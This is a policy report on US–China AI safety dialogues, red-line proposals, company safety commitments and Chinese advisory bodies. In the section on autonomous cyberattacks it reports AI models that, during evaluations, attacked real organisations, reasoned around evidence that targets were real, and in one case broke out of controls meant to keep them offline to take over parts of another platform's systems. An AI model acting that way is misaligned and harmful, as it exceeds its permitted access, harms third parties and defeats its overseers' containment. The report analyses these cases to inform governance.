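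Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the statement the first of its kind by the two countries (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) more precisely called it the first time China had made the statement. Washington had already taken this position, so if the dialogues made a difference, it must have been on the Chinese side, where the evidence is thinnest. CISS sent reports to government departments, but no public source shows that any reached the people who prepared Xi for Lima, or what the Chinese position had been before.

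The dialogue probably helped somewhat. It gave American officials an early sign that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle, and Kahl, who had been Biden's national security adviser when Biden was vice president, could easily have passed this on. But American officials had their own reasons to ask for the statement and might well have obtained it without Brookings or Tsinghua.

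It also leaves out much of what worries the participants. A human may keep the final decision while relying entirely on AI to detect incoming missiles. In the June 2026 report, Qi notes that armed forces embed AI at many points in their systems. Sun Chenghao of CISS says a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to break the chain of nuclear decisions into steps, identify the risks at each one, and persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. Kahl has proposed that the two countries also pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. As of mid-2026 these remained experts' proposals, and both governments had declined to sign the declaration at that year's summit on military AI.

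### The complaint that there are too few scientists

Critics of IDAIS say it consists of worried scientists and lacks security officials. Xu and Sun (2024) make the opposite complaint about AI dialogues in general. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, published on the website China-US Focus, they argue that most participants in Track II dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals. They think this narrows the discussion to geopolitics, and that scientists and company experts would be better at identifying technical problems and would make the talks less political.

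One of the writers, Sun Chenghao, is also on the CISS team, so this is partly an insider's criticism. The team's list supports the criticism. Of the 17 people named in 2024, only Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory on human–computer interaction, is clearly a technical specialist. Most of the others study international relations, security or law. However, Xu and Sun's article does not independently confirm Concordia AI's similar finding, because its resource list includes Concordia's review of the dialogues.

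Xu and Sun might not be satisfied with the scientists who attend IDAIS. They want academics who concentrate on technical matters "rather than discussing existential risks with an alarmist attitude", meaning engineers who can explain why a system fails, whether or not they fear human extinction. Such expertise matters for proposals like the white paper on testing, which calls for armed forces to test AI in harsh and unpredictable conditions and to keep testing it after deployment. A retired diplomat could agree to all of this without knowing whether any existing method would work.

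The two complaints are compatible because they are about different meetings. A few people and institutions connect the two series. Fu Ying helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and later signed an IDAIS statement. The Berggruen Institute has supported both series. Meserole went on to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI. The subjects discussed have also become more similar. The American glossary now defines loss of control and existential risk as well as drones and chains of command. Brookings participants said in July 2026 that both countries worried about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, a concern similar to one in the IDAIS statement from London.

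Governments have also had trouble combining the two kinds of expertise. Drawing on the 2024 Geneva meeting, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that delegations to the renewed official talks pair senior officials with genuine technical experts.

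## Red-line statements and the companies that build frontier models

A red line that scientists, diplomats and retired officers agree on works only if frontier developers observe it. People from several of these companies have signed red-line statements, and many of the companies have made their own safety promises. The signatures don't bind the companies, and the promises mostly let each company set its own limits.

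### The five red lines from Beijing

The best-known list of red lines is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists signed at the second IDAIS meeting that March. The list has five entries, and the signatories expected to add more.

| Red line | What the signatories want to rule out | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or build one at least as capable, without explicit human approval and help | How much human help is enough when AI already writes much of a developer's code |
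| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | How much is undue |
| Weapons | Systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or that breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out cyberattacks by itself, causing serious financial losses or similar harm | How large a loss is serious |
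| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines | How anyone would detect deception that works |

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do. A developer could therefore cross one without anyone being harmed, and evaluators can in principle test for the ability before release. The red line on power seeking instead concerns what a system does.

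The signatories also proposed a way to enforce the list. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a red line, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Access to world markets would depend on a country's rules passing an international audit. The United States and China would have to let outsiders judge how they regulate their leading companies, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

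### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached one as of 5 December 2026 and will almost certainly miss the deadline.

The campaign's plan for 2026 was more modest than its headline demand, since even complete success would have left the treaty to be written later. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would define a fuller set. The year would then end with a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or with a group of willing states starting them. The UN dialogue's next session is in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

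The organisers report that they held six workshops in five countries within six months and spoke to diplomats from more than 20 countries. The same six kinds of risk, including loss of control and cyberattacks, came up at every workshop. The organisers read this as a sign of convergence, though people who attend a workshop on AI red lines probably agree about a good deal before they arrive. American policy is a bigger obstacle than disagreement about the list of risks. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

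### Which companies were in the room

Four of the Beijing signatories came from companies, all of them Chinese. The signatory profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* list them as Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai; Li Hang of ByteDance; Tian Tian of RealAI; and Edward Tian, who chairs the AsiaInfo Group and an investment firm. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the model developer 01.AI, was among the company chiefs who heard the proposal.

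Zhang's and Li's signatures are among the more informative on the list. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China noted that neither had previously voiced major concern about the risks of frontier AI, so unlike the founders of IDAIS, they were probably not already sympathetic. The discussion may have persuaded them. They may also have signed because the statement, as the newsletter added, did not commit their companies to any concrete safety measure.

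In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met privately in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. They were meant to encourage investment in safety research and eventually to find a scientific path to developing advanced AI safely, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, a summary of the Financial Times story. Another summary, Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024), names the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, as the convener.

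An unnamed negotiator said that the White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about the Geneva talks. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that officials were briefed beforehand, while Firstpost reported that they supported the talks. The first account is the safer one, but even on that account, company staff were talking to Chinese experts with the knowledge of three governments, which is better access than is documented for most dialogues.

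ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part in Geneva, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. The American developers therefore met Chinese academics, and five months later the Chinese developers met Western academics in Beijing. People from American and Chinese developers first signed the same IDAIS statement in Venice in September 2024, when the signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist.

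### What a signature commits a company to

The Beijing statement placed no legal duty on any company. A scientist's signature does not bind a company, nor does that of an employee signing in a personal capacity. A company takes on a legal duty when someone with authority to act for it makes a promise that a court would enforce, or when a government imposes the duty by law.

The Global Call's signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. All three signed as individuals, so OpenAI, for example, would break no promise if it trained a model that crossed a line Pachocki had called for. Z.ai is the only well-known developer of frontier models that signed as an organisation. Its signature is a firmer statement of the company's view, but the Global Call asks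 governments to act and requires nothing of Z.ai.

The pattern was similar for the superintelligence statement of October 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), six staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI signed it, but none of those companies' leaders did. Z.ai's chief executive signed, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI did.

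Employees can still put pressure on their managers. The organisers of the Global Call cite a dispute in early 2026 over a US Department of War contract worth $200 million. Anthropic insisted on keeping terms that restricted the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. A company that needs scarce researchers has to take such a letter seriously, but it can still ignore it.

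### How a red line could become binding

Companies could adopt red lines in their own policies or in voluntary commitments with other companies, or the law could impose them. The legal details below describe the two laws as adopted.

| Route | Main requirement | Who is covered | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | Whatever the company writes, usually tests and safeguards tied to dangerous capabilities | The company itself | Its own management, unless a law such as SB 53 applies |
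| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk; do not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay below them | 16 companies at first, including one from mainland China | None beyond publicity |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and disclose risks | 17 Chinese companies | None stated, but the industry ministry stands behind them |
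| Chinese revision, July 2025 | The same, with additions on misuse and international cooperation | No companies named | Disclosure and testing planned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
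| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | Full duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue that train very large models | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

The Seoul commitments come closest to a corporate red line. Companies that sign promise not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments where appropriate, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why, so two companies could keep the same promise while setting very different limits. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join, although organisers had approached others before the summit, according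 to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). By February 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia and the American start-up Magic AI had also signed, according to MLex (2025).

Companies in China made their own promises seven months after Seoul. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has 17 signatories, among them Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek. Singer, who convenes Track II dialogues on AI, found some wording identical to the Seoul text and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired it. The largest difference he found is that, unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese ones do not centre on red lines. The Chinese signatories promise to set "realistic" baselines for risk but do not commit to stopping if a model exceeds them. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time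 when Beijing wanted AI to help the economy.

The Chinese commitments are a disappointing result for the Beijing statement because they contain none of its five red lines. Zhipu, 01.AI and a ByteDance subsidiary all signed them nine months after their people had signed the statement or heard the case for red lines. However, a voluntary promise may lead to regulation more easily in China than in the United States. The industry ministry guides the Alliance, and Singer notes that recommendations from the Alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this happens again, the rules will probably start from the Alliance's commitments, which cover testing, data protection and disclosure.

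The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), from China's network of AI safety institutions, CnAISDA, revises commitments that companies made in 2024. It was released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after scientists at IDAIS finished meeting there. It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and changes the one on frontier research. The earlier version committed companies to studying "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The new one drops that phrase and commits them to assessing and preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. This may be only an editorial change, but it moves the text away from loss of control, which the IDAIS scientists had focused on that week.

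Binding law goes further, though neither the European nor the Californian law copies the Beijing list. The EU AI Act's outright bans cover uses such as social scoring. Providers of the most capable models have to manage risks rather than stay within a fixed limit, and the Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market. SB 53 is more useful for red lines, because California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. A company that wrote one of the Beijing lines into its framework would make it enforceable, but could later remove it by publishing the change and the reason for it. In China, an October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article that provides for stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight of AI, according to AI Safety in China, but the article is a general instruction to government.

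### Whether the companies have complied

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Several of the American developers have such frameworks, and the organisers of the Global Call point to those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early attempts to put red lines into practice. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes overall compliance as "patchy" and reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by the autumn of 2025.

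A developer's willingness to sign these texts seems to be a poor guide to whether it will do the work, and Zhipu is the clearest example. It has endorsed more of them than any other frontier developer. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement and the superintelligence statement, and the company signed the Seoul commitments, the Chinese commitments and the Global Call. Of the five, only the Seoul commitments required it to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and more than half a year after the deadline it had still not done what it promised there. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that had not signed in Seoul, published a detailed risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models.

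AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, which signed the Chinese commitments in 2024, was conspicuously absent from the 2025 round. This is weak evidence that the company had lost interest or withdrawn, because the published revision lists no companies at all. CAICT, the government think tank that led the work, mentions signatory companies in its announcement without naming them, and presents the revision as building on the 2024 commitments. DeepSeek's compliance with its original promises would be better evidence, but most of them are too general for outsiders to check.

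### One red line tested: autonomous cyberattacks

The red line on cyberattacks shows how much the wording matters. The Beijing signatories wanted no system to be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that result in serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The Global Call's example is narrower and would prohibit only the uncontrolled release of attacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that kept such an agent in its laboratory could comply with the Global Call's rule and still break the Beijing one.

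| Developer | Limit on cyber capability | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "critical" level of capability, as the company defines it | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | No formal cyber threshold in the 2025 versions of its policy | Keep studying and testing the capability |
| Zhipu | Promised in Seoul to set its own thresholds; had not done so by autumn 2025 | Not develop or deploy a model that exceeds them |
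| DeepSeek | None in the Chinese commitments | Test models before release and disclose risks |

OpenAI's rule, which the Global Call's organisers quote, is the closest of the four to the Beijing wording because it applies to development as well as release. However, OpenAI can resume work once it has written suitable standards, so the rule is not a prohibition. The Chinese commitments on cybersecurity require a company to protect its own infrastructure from attack, but do not limit how capable its models may be of attacking other people's infrastructure.

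In 2026, several developers found that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic reported on four such incidents. The models were told to break into fictional targets and were wrongly told that they had no internet access, and they then attacked real organisations. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the most serious case for outsiders, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data.

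Other companies had similar incidents. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold's August report for CNN, said that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing company that Anthropic had also used. According to Willison (2026), Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguished these accidents from the incident at OpenAI, where the models themselves broke through the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained extensive control over parts of those systems.

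Whether anyone crossed the Beijing line depends on three parts of its wording. The attacks were autonomous in the ordinary sense, because although testers had told the models to attack something, the models found and chose the real victims without human direction. The harm may not amount to "serious" loss, since the companies disclosed mainly stolen credentials and limited amounts of private data, and none of the accounts gives a figure for financial losses. But the line concerns what a system is able to do, so the loss need not have occurred. Models that could take administrator-level control of a major platform's computers could very probably have caused serious losses there if they had tried.

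The third difficulty is deciding what counts as the system. The models ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. A developer might argue that the bare model is only a component and that the finished product stays within the line. The Beijing signatories largely ruled out that argument by asking for rules on "developed or deployed systems". A model that is less likely to attack infrastructure may also still be able to do so.

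OpenAI's internal model very probably crossed the red line as written. The case is weaker for Anthropic's models, which mostly used basic techniques against poorly protected targets, and too little is public about Meta's and Google's models to judge. If the line required proof of serious financial loss, none of the companies would clearly have crossed it. California's SB 53 sets a still higher threshold, defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

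Nobody had the authority to rule on the question, so the response came from the companies. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It later agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, examine its records and interview staff. At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned their way around evidence that the targets were real. An outsider would have struggled to reach that conclusion from the first report, which suggests that any body enforcing a red line would need the full records. Configuration errors also cannot explain everything, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately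 given a Claude model internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

OpenAI went further. It called the incident a "warning shot", paused a stage of training on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it tested its safeguards. This costly pause looks much like what the Beijing signatories wanted to happen when a system approached a red line, but OpenAI decided how long it lasted. In the same August account, the company wrote that its forthcoming Astra models might have "cyber-critical" capabilities, the level at which its policy calls for a halt. Astra was available to the public by October. OpenAI must have decided either that the model fell below the critical level or that its safeguards were good enough, and it could make that decision itself because the policy was voluntary.

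The incidents brought two leading developers closer to what the dialogues had asked for. Anthropic said it supported a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI, and OpenAI accepted that it might sometimes have to slow the growth of capabilities. Companies that profit from faster development have more reason to resist such limits than academics do, so their support is stronger evidence, though less so for Anthropic, which has long presented itself as safety-minded.

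A limit on what models can do would be especially hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI expects open models to soon reach abilities comparable to those in the Hugging Face incident. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. The leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close them, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), though public reports said Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. In the Chinese commitments, companies promise only "appropriate" safety measures when they release a model openly. A developer that wanted to comply with the Beijing line would have to test for the ability before release and be willing to withhold the model, because it could not recall the weights afterwards.

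## Chinese scientists and advisers: access to Beijing and its limits

Only the Chinese government could make developers in China hold back a dangerous open model, so it matters a great deal whether the Chinese scientists who sign red-line statements have access to it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a small group with strong government connections. Matt Sheehan is less encouraging in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, where he observes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and that powerful people often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners.

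### Five advisers and their contacts with leaders

Four of the five people below have signed IDAIS statements. The fifth, Zheng Nanning, is included because he briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, on AI in April 2025. A dash means that Carnegie, Concordia AI and the Asia Society mention nothing relevant.

| | Main post | Government advisory role | Documented contact with Chinese leaders |
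|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Heads two computing and AI institutes at Tsinghua University | – | Public letter from Xi Jinping; meeting with a Politburo member |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Chairs the national expert committee on AI governance | – |
| Fu Ying | Leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy; former vice foreign minister | – | – |
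| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Sits on the same national committee as Xue | – |
| Zheng Nanning | Former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University | – | Briefed the Politburo |

Yao has the most visible favour from China's leadership, though Xi's letter praised his scientific work, not his opinions on risk. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing about it. A year later, he and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the risk of losing control of AI, but the official summary does not specify which risks they discussed.

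Xue has the firmest advisory role. His committee advised the Ministry of Science and Technology, and in 2021 it published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Singer and colleagues also call him an important adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, but they don't describe any specific meeting or advice.

Fu's influence is the hardest to document. She held high office, and her centre ran the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, but no public record shows whom she now speaks to in government. Zeng's best-documented briefing was to the UN Security Council, where he warned about human extinction. His institute works for the city of Beijing.

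Zheng, who was not one of the familiar names, therefore has the clearest contact with the top leadership. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before July 2025. That month he told the Shanghai conference that an AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what humans can forecast and control. What he told the Politburo three months earlier is not public.

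### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The advisers' main joint achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they present as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in late 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after Max Tegmark raised the subject. At a meeting on economic policy the following month, party leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai then began competing for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute that did not yet exist.

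The campaign for a Chinese institute had a deadline of November 2024, when the Biden administration was to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Foreign contacts told China that it could not be considered for inclusion without an institute of its own. Sheehan reports that leading Chinese experts pressed the government to create one, and that parts of the bureaucracy fought over who would control it. The government settled on a coalition of existing bodies, so it did not have to choose between them. The coalition, CnAISDA, debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, three months after the American meeting.

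Its members include Xue's institute at Tsinghua, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of the two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to advocate for industrial growth.

In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research team or budget, and it listed Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA doesn't test models, although some of its members do. It is not formally part of the government, though contacts told Sheehan that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. Huo Fupeng, an NDRC official, said publicly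 in July 2025 that CnAISDA's members had founded it with government support.

Huo was speaking at CnAISDA's largest event so far, a three-hour session at the World AI Conference. It was the conference's first main session devoted to AI safety. CnAISDA released the revised company commitments there and hosted panels on how countries could verify each other's claims about AI. That autumn, AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA still had no staff or budget and had taken little substantive action.

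CnAISDA seems to have kept its place so far as China's main vehicle for AI safety, at least for technical work, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it. The World AI Cooperation Organization opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding countries, but its programme is mostly about training and computing for developing countries. At that month's World AI Conference, CnAISDA and several of its members still appeared in technical workshops and international dialogues, according to Paul Triolo's account for the Asia Society.

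Some of those members have become more capable. The Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs a large system for evaluating models, and Zeng's institute tests for catastrophic risks. But according to Triolo, there is little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a company's model before release, or that a poor result would stop the release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

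### Who decides on AI in Beijing

Sheehan maps the bodies that make Chinese AI policy, as does the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Sheehan warns that outsiders can see little of the internal politics and that parts of his map are informed speculation. The last column of the table below adds the known links between each body and people who take part in the dialogues.

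| Body | Role in AI | Known link to dialogue participants |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and the Politburo | Political direction and approval | Yao's meeting with one member |
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces binding rules; requires registration and testing of models | Indirect: Zeng co-led a report for a conference it organises |
| NDRC | Coordinates AI policy among ministries | CnAISDA reportedly comes under it |
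| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on science; funds major projects | The expert committee of Xue and Zeng |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses, standards and technical testing | Two of its research bodies belong to CnAISDA |
| Foreign ministry | International talks | Relies on Xue's institute, where Fu is honorary dean |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls | None |
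| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime and network security | None |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence; tests related to cyber vulnerabilities | A scholar from a think tank linked to it |
| The military | Military AI | Retired officers |

The participants' closest ties are to the foreign ministry, which has little power over AI within China. The ministry depends heavily on outside experts such as Xue, but the Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical skill to direct the planners, regulators, police or army. An adviser could therefore shape what Chinese diplomats say about AI safety without changing what DeepSeek has to do before releasing a model.

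The Cyberspace Administration could change that, and it is close to the top leadership. It serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. For years it focused mainly on politically sensitive content, but in the past two years or so it has also addressed cyberattacks and AI agents. In 2025 two bodies under it published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks, including loss of control, that now guides new technical standards. Zeng has a link to the regulator, but it is weak. The report he co-led for its World Internet Conference in November 2025 proposed emergency procedures for halting dangerous models, but the official summaries of the main sessions did not address AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

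The NDRC may be the most useful connection. It has coordinated AI policy since soon after ChatGPT's release, and He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic talks with Washington, used to run the commission. But its main interests are growth and computing infrastructure, and outsiders do not seem to know how often it consults CnAISDA.

The security services have their own experts and concerns. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. The manual warned that the software could spread misinformation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This shows that the ministry watches AI agents closely, but the risk it described was far less severe than human extinction. Since 2018 the armed forces have had special groups that look for commercial breakthroughs with military uses and send assessments to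 their superiors. Xi can therefore hear about frontier AI as a military opportunity from people whom no IDAIS scientist is known to have met.

### Loss of control in official language

Chinese leaders have talked for years about controlling AI. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* records that Premier Li Qiang called human control a red line at Davos in January 2024. The official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session that Zheng briefed mentions unprecedented risks and includes a call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In Chinese policy, however, "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

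Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he spoke at the World AI Conference, his first in-person appearance there (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. She doubted that he meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. The day before, an essay in the party's leading theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

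That journal, *Qiushi*, removed much of the ambiguity in November, when it published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on how to meet the challenges of governing AI worldwide. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* stated that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added, in terms Yao or Bengio could have used, that AI might develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival. The editors evidently did not consider this a mistake, because an extract on the journal's website 11 days later, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the passage in full.

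The same essay is much more cautious about remedies. It endorses red lines and human control, but also calls for room for industry to experiment. For international cooperation, 青原 recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, arguing that distrust between great powers makes joint risk assessment difficult. This may be realistic, but it postpones cooperation on the danger to human survival.

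Other evidence suggests that loss of control ranks low in practice. In November 2025 CAICT, the government think tank behind the Chinese company commitments and a member of CnAISDA, published a method for ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, below data leaks from some commercial chatbots. It rated the severity very high but the near-term likelihood low, and recommended long-term monitoring. The ranking predates the 2026 incidents in which models attacked real organisations during tests, so a new one might differ. CAICT has since invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

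Two people who attended the July 2026 conference for the Asia Society had different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still meant mainly security and control of information. Developers treated it as a compliance matter, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and thought Chinese views had changed greatly in a year. He focused mostly on the safety institutes, where Graylin also saw growing interest. Both accounts could be right if concern has spread faster among the institutes than among the companies.

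Graylin's description of the regulators may already be out of date. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, and a third version of the Safety Governance Framework came out the same month. Nicolas Miailhe, a French organiser of AI safety meetings, said in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that the new version explicitly names the risk.

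The second version warned that open models would help criminals to train malicious ones, but it proposed only to strengthen assessment, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying. In *DigiChina*'s discussion of Xi's speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. A rule requiring companies to test for loss of control before release would be stronger evidence that Beijing prioritises that risk than another speech would be.

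### Whether the advisers caused the change

Chinese advisers have shaped some of the wording of official policy. Sheehan writes that principles from the science ministry's expert committees influenced later documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative that China launched in October 2023. Xue chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, which is about the clearest link in the public record between an adviser and a national policy text. But those norms came out two years before the first IDAIS meeting, so Xue's influence on them is not evidence that the dialogue influenced policy.

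CnAISDA's founding document is better evidence of the dialogues' influence. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for early warning of AI systems that could cause catastrophe, and both ideas appear in earlier IDAIS statements. Xue and Yao had signed those statements, and their institutes hosted CnAISDA's launch, so they almost certainly brought the ideas with them. The ideas reached an association with government backing but did not become regulation.

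There are several other explanations for the change among top leaders. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed it largely to the development of the technology, and then to Chinese groups that raised the issue and won some attention. Lu links it to the success of Chinese models, whose dangers seemed remote while they lagged. As they approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to reassure foreign customers and to look like a responsible leader. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the advisers, think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions.

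These explanations make the advisers' role smaller, but still real. Better models and the wish for influence abroad explain when leaders became interested, but not why officials adopted the vocabulary of red lines and loss of control when Beijing already had a well-developed language of content security. The advisers could supply that new vocabulary, along with foreign contacts and institutes able to staff a new body. Without them, China would probably still have started to worry about powerful AI, but later or in different terms.

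### Why Chinese signatures mean something different

Chinese participants tend to be closer to their state than Western ones are to theirs. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and professors are one of the main routes by which ideas reach the leadership. The party's aims for AI also seriously constrain scientists and companies, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues. A Chinese professor who leads a state-backed institute has to consider whether the authorities will object to a statement before signing it, while an American professor can sign one that the White House strongly opposes and keep their job.

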